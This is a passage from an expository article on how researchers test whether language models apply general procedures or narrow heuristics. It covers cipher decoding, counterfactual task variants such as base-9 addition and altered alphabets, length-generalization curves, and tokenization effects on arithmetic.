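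The same reasoning could explain o1's scores. A system that decodes each letter correctly 98.5% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 50 letters of a sentence right about 47% of the time. In an ordinary sentence, it could correct most of its errors, which might raise its accuracy to 92%. o1 has not been shown to work this way, but a noisy rule-follower could have produced both scores. Sensitivity to the answer's likelihood therefore rules out an exact rule but does very little to distinguish a noisy rule-follower from a heuristic ensemble.

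However, this argument can't explain why GPT-4 failed on a shift of 2, because the right answers, and therefore their likelihoods, were the same for every shift. A single procedure that took the shift size as an input should have been about equally precise for all shifts, or less precise for larger ones. GPT-4 probably had no such procedure when it answered directly. It may have learned a separate letter table for each common shift, which would work on any text with that shift but not on other shifts.

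Wrong answers are also informative. If a model decodes one letter incorrectly and then tries to repair the error, its answer should still be close to the correct one. On rot-13, GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-character changes away from the correct sentence, which fits this account. On a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and GPT-4 sometimes produced famous quotations almost unrelated to the coded text, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

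*CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark for decrypting messages, reports that models often replaced a word with a synonym. Single-letter slips cannot easily produce this error because the synonym has different letters. The models seem to have decrypted part of the text and filled in the rest from context. Adding noise to 40 highly predictable messages lowered Claude 3.5's score from 59.17 to 25.08 and o1-mini's from 24.25 to 5.83.

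A tester can remove all help from context by using random strings of letters. No answer is then much more likely than another, so the score measures how precisely the model decodes. A model that follows the rule with some noise should get about as many letters right as it does in scrambled sentences, while one that relies on familiar words should do much worse.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested two reasoning models on nonsense words. QwQ-32B often rejected its own decoding because the result was not English, and it ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 also questioned its non-English results but solved the decoding task. When encoding, it wrote correct intermediate steps but gave a wrong final answer. These failures look more like those of a model that follows a rule but has a strong bias toward English than those of a model without a procedure.

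These reasoning models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The test designs still apply to newer models, as long as the items are hard enough to cause some errors.

Favoring likely answers makes sense only when the text is likely to be ordinary. Someone who asks a model to decode a password or copy a serial number needs the exact string, even if it is unlikely, and a plausible wrong answer is worse than an obvious failure.

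### What the training text teaches

A gap in a finished model's accuracy between frequent and rare items is only a correlation. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead changed the training data and observed what small models learned. They used questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is larger, but France comes first in the question and occurs more often in the training text, so a model that picks the more frequent name or the name listed first will wrongly answer France.

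Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with varying amounts of correct comparisons of two named items. At each stage of training, they fitted a statistical model to predict the network's choices from the names' frequencies, their positions and the items' true values. They then removed each of these predictors in turn to measure how much worse the predictions became. When comparisons made up 0.1% of the training text, the network first chose the more frequent name, then chose by position, and finally chose by the true values. At 0.01% or less, it never got past choosing by position. At 1%, it went directly from choosing by frequency to choosing by the true values.

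When Chan and colleagues selected natural text that mentioned all the countries about equally often, the frequency phase was much weaker and the network learned the task sooner. Training a model from scratch on altered data provides causal evidence that studying a finished model can't. However, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, selecting text that mentions Madagascar as often as the United States also changes the topics in the training data.

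They found the same order in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on natural text alone. At the earliest available stage of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Eight of these asked for the smaller item, where choosing the more frequent name is usually wrong. Asking for both the larger and the smaller item separates the heuristic from the right answer, as the HANS pairs do. The models with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare countries by area, but those with 1 and 7 billion never did.

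In the small models, the frequency heuristic weakened with training but never disappeared. Even late in training, these models were more accurate when the right answer was the country that appeared more often in the training data. A model that chooses mostly by the true values can still have a small frequency gap, so such a gap doesn't show that heuristics produce most of its answers.

Frequency also affects how a model represents what it knows. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines facts such as which city is a country's capital. For some relations, one simple calculation turns the model's internal state for any country into its state for the capital. Such calculations worked better when the two names occurred together more often in training (a correlation of 0.82). They became reliable once the pairs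 in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. The model still has to store the facts, but it retrieved them in a more uniform way when they were frequent in training. Better accuracy on common items can therefore come from a more general mechanism as well as from more memorization.

Merullo and colleagues also used a model's internal representations to estimate how often terms had occurred in its training data. A predictor built on OLMo estimated the frequency of answers in GPT-J's training data to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the probability and accuracy of the model's answers. This method could help testers who have a model's parameters but not its training data. Testers who can only query a model have to rely on counts from public text, which carries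 the risk illustrated by rot-13.

Razeghi and colleagues asked whether models are more accurate on numbers that appear often in their training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied which training documents a model draws on when it answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would have changed if a given document had counted for more or less in training. They applied the method to 5 million documents and two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations.

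The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced the model's answer to one mathematical question tended to influence its answers to others of the same type with different numbers. Many of the most influential documents showed how to solve such problems with formulas or computer code.

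Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied procedures learned from these documents rather than retrieving answers. Their evidence is strong against stored answers for these questions, but weaker against many narrow heuristics, because a document that teaches a widely useful heuristic would also influence many questions of the same type. Their finding doesn't conflict with the one about GPT-J's multiplication. They chose tasks on which the models scored at least 80%, and the models wrote out their steps, whereas GPT-J answered directly and was mostly wrong.

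## Testing familiar tasks with one convention changed

A tester can keep the items in a familiar task and change a convention that the task takes for granted. In base 10, 47 + 38 is 85. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 8 leaves 6 and carries 1, and the answer is 86. The steps of column addition are otherwise the same, so a rule that covers any base should work about as well in base 9, while a pattern such as "a 7 and an 8 give a final 5" fails there.

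A *counterfactual variant* is a familiar task with one convention changed and the procedure kept. The name comes from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?* They write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions under which someone does the task:

f_base 10(47, 38) = 85

f_base 9(47, 38) = 86

An ordinary test uses new inputs x and leaves the condition w at its usual value, whereas Wu and colleagues change w. The altered condition only has to be less common in text than the usual one.

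### Building a variant and checking that the model understood it

A tester can build a variant in five steps:

1. Choose a task that the model does well in its usual form, since otherwise there is no accuracy to lose.
2. Find a convention that most texts leave unstated, such as base 10 or the starting position in chess. Change only that, and state the change in the prompt.
3. Remove items that have the same answer under both conventions. The sum 12 + 34 is 46 in base 9 and in base 10, and so is every sum in which no column reaches nine. About 24% of two-digit base-9 sums are like this, so a model that ignored the instruction would score 24% on a random sample. The sums used by Wu and colleagues can have included very few of them, because Claude scored 99.8% in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9.
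4. Make the two versions as equal in difficulty as possible.
5. Add a *comprehension check*, an easier question that uses the same description of the altered convention and also has a different answer under the usual one.

To check whether a model understood that numbers were in base 9, Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes next. The number after 38 is 40 in base 9 and 39 in base 10. The check also has to include numbers such as 35, which don't cause a carry, to catch a model that always carries. A model that passes the check but gets the sums wrong probably didn't misread the prompt.

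Wu and colleagues also invented a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. One of their check questions asks for item 4 of "qrstu", which is "t" in the altered version and "u" in ordinary Python. A model can fail this check because it reads code badly, even if it understood the new convention. Passing is not conclusive either, since a model may apply the new convention when asked about it directly and go back to the old one halfway through a longer problem.

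### What happened on eleven tasks

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 on eleven tasks, with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step" in the prompt. These are some of GPT-4's scores with the phrase:

| Task | Change | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting what a program prints | Lists numbered from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
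| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Giving the coordinates of objects in a room | Compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
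| Naming a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |

The other four tasks were writing programs, finding the subject and verb of sentences with unusual word order, writing code that draws objects upside down or on their side, and finding chords on a guitar or ukulele with altered tuning. GPT-4 also did worse on the altered version of each.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drops to procedures that work only under the usual conditions. They give equal weight to the finding that most altered scores were well above chance. In SET, the model had to pick the third card from the ten left on the board, so guessing would give about 10%, and GPT-4 scored 61%. Guessing the sum of two numbers would almost never succeed. Chess is an exception. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing could produce a score like the 53.6% observed. Models that did better on a usual task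 also tended to do better on its altered version, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

A drop in accuracy depends on the model as well as the task. Rotating the compass directions by 180 degrees lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 9% but raised PaLM-2's from 84% to 91%.

### Addition in five bases

The results for addition say more about the mechanism, because Wu and colleagues used several bases. GPT-4 scored as follows on 1,000 sums in each:

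| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100% |

Programmers use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. When GPT-4 answered directly, its accuracy was 59 points lower in base 9 than in base 8. Like its failure on a cipher shift of 2, this suggests that it has separate knowledge of each common case.

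GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked sums. It reached 86.9% in base 11, 88.7% in base 16 and 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that extra examples helped less and less, but the improvement is equally important for identifying the mechanism. Base 9 has 81 pairs of digits, and 16 two-digit sums contain at most 32 of them, so GPT-4 cannot have just copied column results from the examples. It could probably follow much of a general procedure once the prompt had shown it how. The examples included written steps, so the results are evidence about GPT-4's written reasoning, not its direct answers.

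GPT-4's accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer, from 98.2% with two digits to 83.4% with four in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues interpret the slower decline in base 10 as a sign of memorization. But a model that follows the general rule and makes random errors could also produce the base-9 figures. If errors in each column are independent, four-digit accuracy should be about the square of two-digit accuracy, and the square of 38.6% is 14.9%. The same calculation gives 55% for base 16, however, and GPT-4 scored 9.1%.

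Arithmetic in base 9 and base 11 may simply be harder than in base 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an additional digit and that base-9 sums are slightly longer on average. They did not test people, but they expect that people would cope given enough time. Scores from people on the same items would show how much harder a variant is, and such scores are available from a dispute over a different task.

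### Letter strings in altered alphabets

In a letter-string puzzle, "a b c d" turns into "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 did better on average than the students on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it could reason by analogy. Hodel and West objected in *Response* (2023) that similar puzzles might be in the training data, and repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet. They used people's scores only to check that the new puzzles made sense.

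Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others from symbols that are not letters. The prompt listed the alphabet before each puzzle. In one alphabet, "b" and "u" had swapped places, so the letter after "t" was "b". They gave the puzzles to three GPT models and to 263 people recruited online. Some puzzles also had one, two or three complications, such as a reversed target string or doubled letters. Averaged over all the alphabets in the test, the scores were:

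| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| One | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Two | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| Three | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Most of the evidence comes from the simplest puzzles. On these, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply with the altered alphabets, above all with symbols. The hardest puzzles provide little evidence because people and models did badly on them even with the normal alphabet. People's accuracy also fell substantially on puzzles that had one complication and used symbols, so a model's failure on those may only reflect their difficulty.

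Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models count badly. They let a version of GPT-4 write and run code, but did not tell it to use code for counting or that positions mattered. Without code, GPT-4 did much worse than people, but with code its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the 196 human participants.

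When GPT-4 used code, it typically looked up the letters' positions, found the rule itself and then ran more code to apply it. Of its 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping the second and fourth letters when the intended rule was to put the letters in order. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors were of this kind. Webb and colleagues also tried a new alphabet, in case the published puzzles were in the training data, and got nearly identical results.

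GPT-4 solved one of ten puzzles of one type. It used code to measure the distance between letters on that puzzle but not on the other nine. This is the best evidence for the counting explanation, although it comes from only ten puzzles.

In the main comparison, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to run code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer. The version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, and they ran it again whenever it declined to answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning. Testing a version that writes out its reasoning but can't run code would separate the two effects. They also gave the version with code only 120 puzzles, of which it solved 70, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between it and people.

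To check comprehension, Lewis and Mitchell asked the models for the letter before or after a given letter in each altered alphabet, and accuracy was generally high. This doesn't rule out the counting explanation, because a model that can find a neighboring letter can still fail a puzzle that requires several such steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, four in a row succeed about 66% of the time.

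Counting is a less plausible explanation for another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used three-by-three grids of digits in which the solver has to fill in a blank, normally in the bottom right corner. When they put the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 47.7%, though it had correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a sample grid. People's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. When the digits were replaced with symbols, GPT-4 still scored 79.2%. Its method therefore carried over to new symbols but depended on the blank coming last.

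### Sums written in unfamiliar symbols

A tester can apply the same idea to addition by replacing the digits. In *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models sums of two whole numbers up to 2^64, a 20-digit number. Accuracy was between 73.8% and 99.8% with ordinary digits, and at most 7.5% when they replaced each digit with another symbol, such as 7 with y. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorized patterns and have not learned the rule.

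A score that low does not exclude a general rule, because of the number of symbols the model has to look up. Two 20-digit numbers contain 40 symbols, and an answer in the new notation needs about 20 more. Suppose a model adds perfectly and gets each symbol right 95% of the time:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The model would answer fewer than 5% of the sums correctly. A fairer test would also have the model translate the symbols without adding, then compare its translation score with its score on the sums.

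Yan and colleagues report another result that is harder to reconcile with the models following a rule. Stating the rules of addition in the prompt lowered performance by 81.2% on average, whereas asking models to explain their own method left accuracy about the same. A system that already applies the rules should gain little from reading them, but it should not lose most of its accuracy. The added text could also have distracted the models or changed how they laid out their answers, which a tester could check by adding an equally long passage on an unrelated subject. Models also often gave different answers when the two numbers were swapped, an inconsistency that needs its own test. A later version of the paper, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, covers 12 leading models.

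Shorter sums in strange symbols can be easy. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, used numbers of three to five digits and replaced each digit and operator with a word or a string of letters. In one prompt, "what" stands for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign, so that "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" encodes 34825 + 6071. The model sees the full list of meanings first. De Leeuw and colleagues used the same five sums at every level and varied how misleading the words were. The share of correct sums was:

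| What the symbols spell | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a long answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The first row suggests that these models had little difficulty with new symbols themselves, so length probably accounts for part of the collapse that Yan and colleagues saw. Within each column, the arithmetic and the number of symbols stay the same, so extra translation steps cannot explain the decline. Misread instructions do not explain GPT-4o's decline either, since it attempted the sum every time. A procedure that treated symbols as arbitrary marks would be just as accurate when the marks happened to form a question.

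The experiment is small, though. The 50 answers in each cell are ten attempts at each of five sums, and attempts at the same sum tend to succeed or fail together. The paper's statistical tests treat every answer as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. GPT-4o and r1 also have identical scores in four of the five rows, which is unlikely to happen by chance and could be a copying error. The results for o1 and v3 are close to what a model that follows the rule but makes random errors would produce.

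### Following rules for invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) uses unfamiliar conventions to argue for the opposite conclusion. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper, and people often use it to mean that language models only recombine surface patterns in text. Zimmerman and colleagues described fictional languages in plain English, with features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and asked models to write in them or translate into them without examples of correct output. Familiar word sequences often lead to wrong answers in these tasks, so a model can succeed only by using the meaning of the instructions.

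A preliminary report covers some of the 14 rules that one group is testing. The group ran each model 50 times on each rule and varied the wording of most prompts. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, most models followed most of the rules, and some outputs matched a complex translation key exactly.

The findings of Zimmerman and colleagues are good evidence against explaining the models' behavior by word co-occurrence alone, but weaker evidence for general rules. They set out to show that some abstraction exists, and a model can move in the direction an instruction requires while still getting much of the output wrong. They also say that familiar patterns strongly constrained what the models wrote. In addition, a set of narrow heuristics may include patterns more abstract than word sequences. The findings fit those of Wu and colleagues, whose models partly adapted to new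 conventions but lost accuracy.

The scores above are not estimates for current systems. Zimmerman and colleagues' 2026 study used GPT-4o and versions of Qwen, OLMo and Llama, which were not that year's strongest models. The other scores come from models released between 2022 and early 2025, apart from a single trial of OpenAI's later o3 by De Leeuw and colleagues. In that trial, o3 recognized the sum hidden in the question about France but answered 9496 instead of 40896.

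### School problems with new names and numbers

A milder change keeps every convention and alters only the details. GSM-Symbolic (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, gives grade-school word problems new names and numbers. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites this work as evidence that language models predict likely text instead of applying rules.

Changing a name in a problem should not affect any method of solving it. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on the original text. Changing a number is a less clean test, and the new numbers must match the originals in size and carries, as in a frequency test.

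The statistical objection to such comparisons is that a small drop can be chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on both versions of a 100-question test. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is:

√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) ≈ 4.2 points

A drop of up to about 8 points could therefore be due to chance. Writing many versions of each question reduces the uncertainty, but less than the number of versions suggests, because a model tends to get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong. Testing many models on the same questions also helps less than the number of models suggests, because an unusually hard set will lower all their scores. The right analysis compares each altered question with its original and counts all versions of a question as one unit.

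Other alterations produce drops far too large to be due to chance. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) reports a test with puzzles in which the number of workers determines how much they produce. The experimenters changed working together to walking together, so the number of people no longer affected the answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 33.3%, and Gemini 1.5's fell from 94.7% to 19.3%.

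The new puzzle needs a different calculation, so it is not a counterfactual variant. It is more like the HANS sentence pairs, where the familiar shortcut leads to a wrong answer that the tester can predict. The drop therefore shows that the models often failed to choose the right procedure, but it gives little evidence about whether they could have carried it out.

### Finding out why accuracy dropped

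A large drop on a variant has at least four possible explanations, and each calls for its own control:

| Explanation | What the answers look like in base 9 | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a rule with the usual convention built in | Correct base-10 sums, such as 85 for 47 + 38 | Count the wrong answers that would be right in base 10 |
| Translating takes extra steps | Mistakes in converting numbers, with correct addition in between | Test the conversions separately |
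| The model misread the instruction | Failure on the comprehension check as well | Run the check with the same description, on items where the bases differ |
| The model uses patterns that do not transfer | Much better scores in common bases than in rare ones | Compare variants of similar difficulty, such as bases 8 and 9 |

The control for translation gives a number to compare with the result. Suppose a model converts each base-9 number to base 10 correctly 95% of the time, adds correctly 99% of the time and converts the answer back correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, its accuracy should be:

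0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.80

The extra steps could then fully explain a score near 80%, but not one of 23%. The model may not use this route, but the calculation shows how much the extra steps could lower the score.

A rule fixed to base 10 is harder to distinguish from a set of base-10 patterns, because both give 85 for 47 + 38 even when the problem is in another base. Worked examples in the new base can help if they use only some of the digit pairs and the test sums use only the others. If the examples never add 7 and 8, but the model then correctly adds numbers that end in 7 and 8, it has probably changed the carrying point of a procedure it already had. If it improves only on the pairs in the examples, it has probably learned new patterns.

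Success on an unfamiliar variant is more informative than failure, provided the variant is unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies that train the models can be sure it is. When they swapped north and south, accuracy usually dropped less than it did for other changes to the compass, perhaps because some plotting software draws its vertical axis upside down. A tester can reduce the risk that a model has seen the variant before by generating a new convention at random for each run, such as a new order for the alphabet, and checking that accuracy is similar across runs.

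## Testing longer inputs and larger numbers

*Length generalization* is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Column addition works the same way on three digits as on three hundred, so using longer test inputs is the simplest way to create the large difference between training and test data that Zaremba and Sutskever wanted.

Since a noisy rule-follower also does worse on longer sums, the shape of the decline is more informative than the decline itself.

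### Smooth declines and cliffs

Suppose a model follows the rule and makes an error with probability e at each step. It gets one step right with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, it gets all n steps right with this probability:

accuracy = (1 − e)^n

For e = 0.5%, accuracy is about 90% at 20 steps, 61% at 100 and 37% at 200. It halves every 138 steps or so, and nothing special happens at the longest training length. A model whose heuristics cover only the training lengths should instead do well up to that length and then fail almost completely, which gives a cliff. One formula for a cliff is:

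accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp((n − m) / w))

Here m is the length at which accuracy is 50%, and w is larger when the drop is more gradual.

To fit either curve, a tester looks for the values of e, or of m and w, that make the observed results most probable. If the model got k of N sums right at some length and the curve predicts accuracy p there, that length contributes k ln p + (N − k) ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, and the best fit has the highest total. Here are the two best fits to some invented results, with 100 sums at each length:

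| Digits | Sums right | Implied error per step | Smooth curve | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 0.10% | 87% | 100% |
| 20 | 97 | 0.15% | 76% | 99% |
| 30 | 96 | 0.14% | 66% | 92% |
| 40 | 52 | 1.6% | 58% | 49% |
| 50 | 3 | 6.8% | 50% | 7% |

The third column is the value of e that would produce each score by itself. It should be roughly constant for a noisy rule-follower, but here it jumps after 30 digits. The log-likelihood is −230.3 for the smooth curve and −125.7 for the cliff. Because the cliff has the advantage of one more adjustable number, the tester should compare the curves on the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. The smooth curve scores 462.6 and the cliff 255.5, and statisticians usually treat a difference of 10 as strong evidence for the curve with the lower score.

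The horizontal axis of an accuracy plot has to count steps, which are not always proportional to digits. Multiplying two n-digit numbers in columns takes n² one-digit products, so a smooth decline in accuracy per step looks much steeper when plotted against digits.

### Multiplication in 2023

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested OpenAI's models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 59% on products of two three-digit numbers, but accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew toward five digits. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. If a model followed the general rule but made random errors at a constant rate per product, a score of 59% on three-digit numbers would imply about 23% on five-digit numbers (0.59^(25/9)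 ≈ 0.23). The models did worse, although this estimate leaves out the additions.

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications to check whether the models merely lacked practice. The problems covered all sizes in which neither number had more than four digits and the two digit counts multiplied to nine or less, so the training range included three digits by three but not four by three. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on new problems of the trained sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on other sizes. Training it on written intermediate steps gave the same result. It did not improve outside the range even after 420,000 training steps, which cost $50,000.

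Dziri and colleagues also worked out which parts of an answer a model could get without doing the full multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit is strongly related to their first digits. The models learned both patterns, which fits a set of heuristics better than a general rule applied with random errors.

They concluded that such models match pieces of calculations they have seen, and that writing out steps could not solve the problem. Their evidence is good for GPT-3 as they trained it, but the general conclusion was too strong, because some of the models and training methods described below handle numbers far longer than their training examples. Kreitner and colleagues found that direct multiplication is still hard for much newer models.

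### Adding numbers a few digits longer

A tester who queries a finished model rarely knows the longest sum in its training data. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) set the limit themselves by further training six small open models on 50,000 random additions of up to 6, 15, 20 or 30 digits, depending on the model. (The title refers to the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that no finite record of sums settles which rule someone is following.) They tested each model on 2,000 sums per range and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

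Each model had one version trained on ordinary text and another trained with extra help in handling numbers. For the three smallest models, a *number module* turned each number into a single internal representation and wrote the answer from the units digit up, with the columns already aligned. The other models kept the ordinary text but received *number features*, which added information about each number's value, and extra training on things such as carries. Qwen3-0.6B also had a version with *position markers* showing which column each digit was in.

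| Model | Longest training numbers | Input | Within range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Number module | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | Text | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | Number module | 100% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
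| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Number module | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Position markers | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
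| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Lucie-7B shows the clearest sudden drop in accuracy. A model that followed a general rule with occasional errors and got 98.6% of sums right within 30 digits should still get more than 95% right at 31 or 32, but Lucie got 13.6%. The zeros for GPT-2 and OPT on ordinary text are less informative, because those models could not add well within the training range either.

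With the number module, three different models scored between 58% and 59% just outside the range, and about 1.4% when tested farther out. Such similar scores suggest that the module limited performance, whatever each model had learned about addition.

With position markers, Qwen's accuracy on numbers of 23 or 24 digits rose from 0% to 34.2%, although the markers give no information about how to carry or what to do in a column. The earlier 0% therefore doesn't show that Qwen had failed to learn how to add a column. Barman and colleagues count this as a positive result, but they point out that a large gap remained and that lining up digits is not the same as carrying out a procedure reliably. They also acknowledge that a test on longer numbers measures both the ability to represent a long number and the ability to add it, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two.

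### A correct sum from an incorrect calculation

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues put the rule in the prompt. They gave models a short program that adds two numbers one column at a time, and asked them to write down every intermediate state and then the sum. They tested 100 pairs of numbers at each length. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right at 5 digits and 39% at 35. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%.

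Qwen's decline is close to what the formula predicts for a noisy rule-follower. An accuracy of 90% at 5 digits implies an error rate of about 2.1% per digit, which gives an accuracy of about 48% at 35 digits. But its written states show that it was not using the program to get its answers. It removed the last digits correctly in over 99.9% of steps but got the carry right in only 49.4%, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote an output of all zeros and then gave the right answer, 96460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the value its final state would have returned.

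The model may have added by some other rule and written down the states without using them. A smooth decline in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about which procedure the model used, and the written steps show only that it did not use the one in the prompt. A tester who asks for steps should check whether they lead to the final answer.

### How digits are grouped into tokens

The way a number is split into tokens can also depend on its length. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have a token for every number of one, two or three digits and normally group digits from left to right. These models receive 4738 as "473" and "8", and 12947 as "129" and "47", so the last token covers only the units in the first number but the tens and units in the second. Commas make the grouping start from the right, so 4,738 becomes "4" and "738", 12,947 becomes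 "12" and "947", and both last tokens cover the hundreds, tens and units.

Accuracy was much higher with commas. The models' errors on ordinary numbers followed regular patterns, which Singh and Strouse take as a sign of systematic computation. The models could also rewrite numbers from one grouping to the other, and they recovered the lost accuracy when they did this before adding.

In these models, adding one digit to a number changes the grouping as well as the number of steps. A tester who compares 6-digit sums with 7-digit sums may see accuracy drop for reasons unrelated to carrying, then rise again at 9 digits, where the grouping is even. The grouping of the answer can cause the same problem. In 738 + 947 = 1685, each input is one token, but the answer splits into "168" and "5". To separate these effects, the tester can run every sum with and without commas and test each length from,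 say, 6 to 15 digits instead of only 5, 10 and 15. Some models, including the LLaMA and PaLM models of that time, use one token per digit and don't have this problem.

### Long repetitive tasks

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, fitted curves to the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on three tasks, all done without tools. The first was adding two numbers of equal length. The second was replacing each letter in a string with the next one in an alphabet of 4, 9, 13 or 26 letters, wrapping from the last letter to the first. The third, given only to the Gemini models, was multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics position by position while keeping track of an overall factor of 1, −1, i or −i.

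They put ten problems in each prompt and usually tested 100 per length. Because answers in the same reply tend to succeed or fail together, Hou and colleagues estimated the strength of this effect for each curve and adjusted the AIC for it. They then compared the smooth curve with a version in which errors accumulate:

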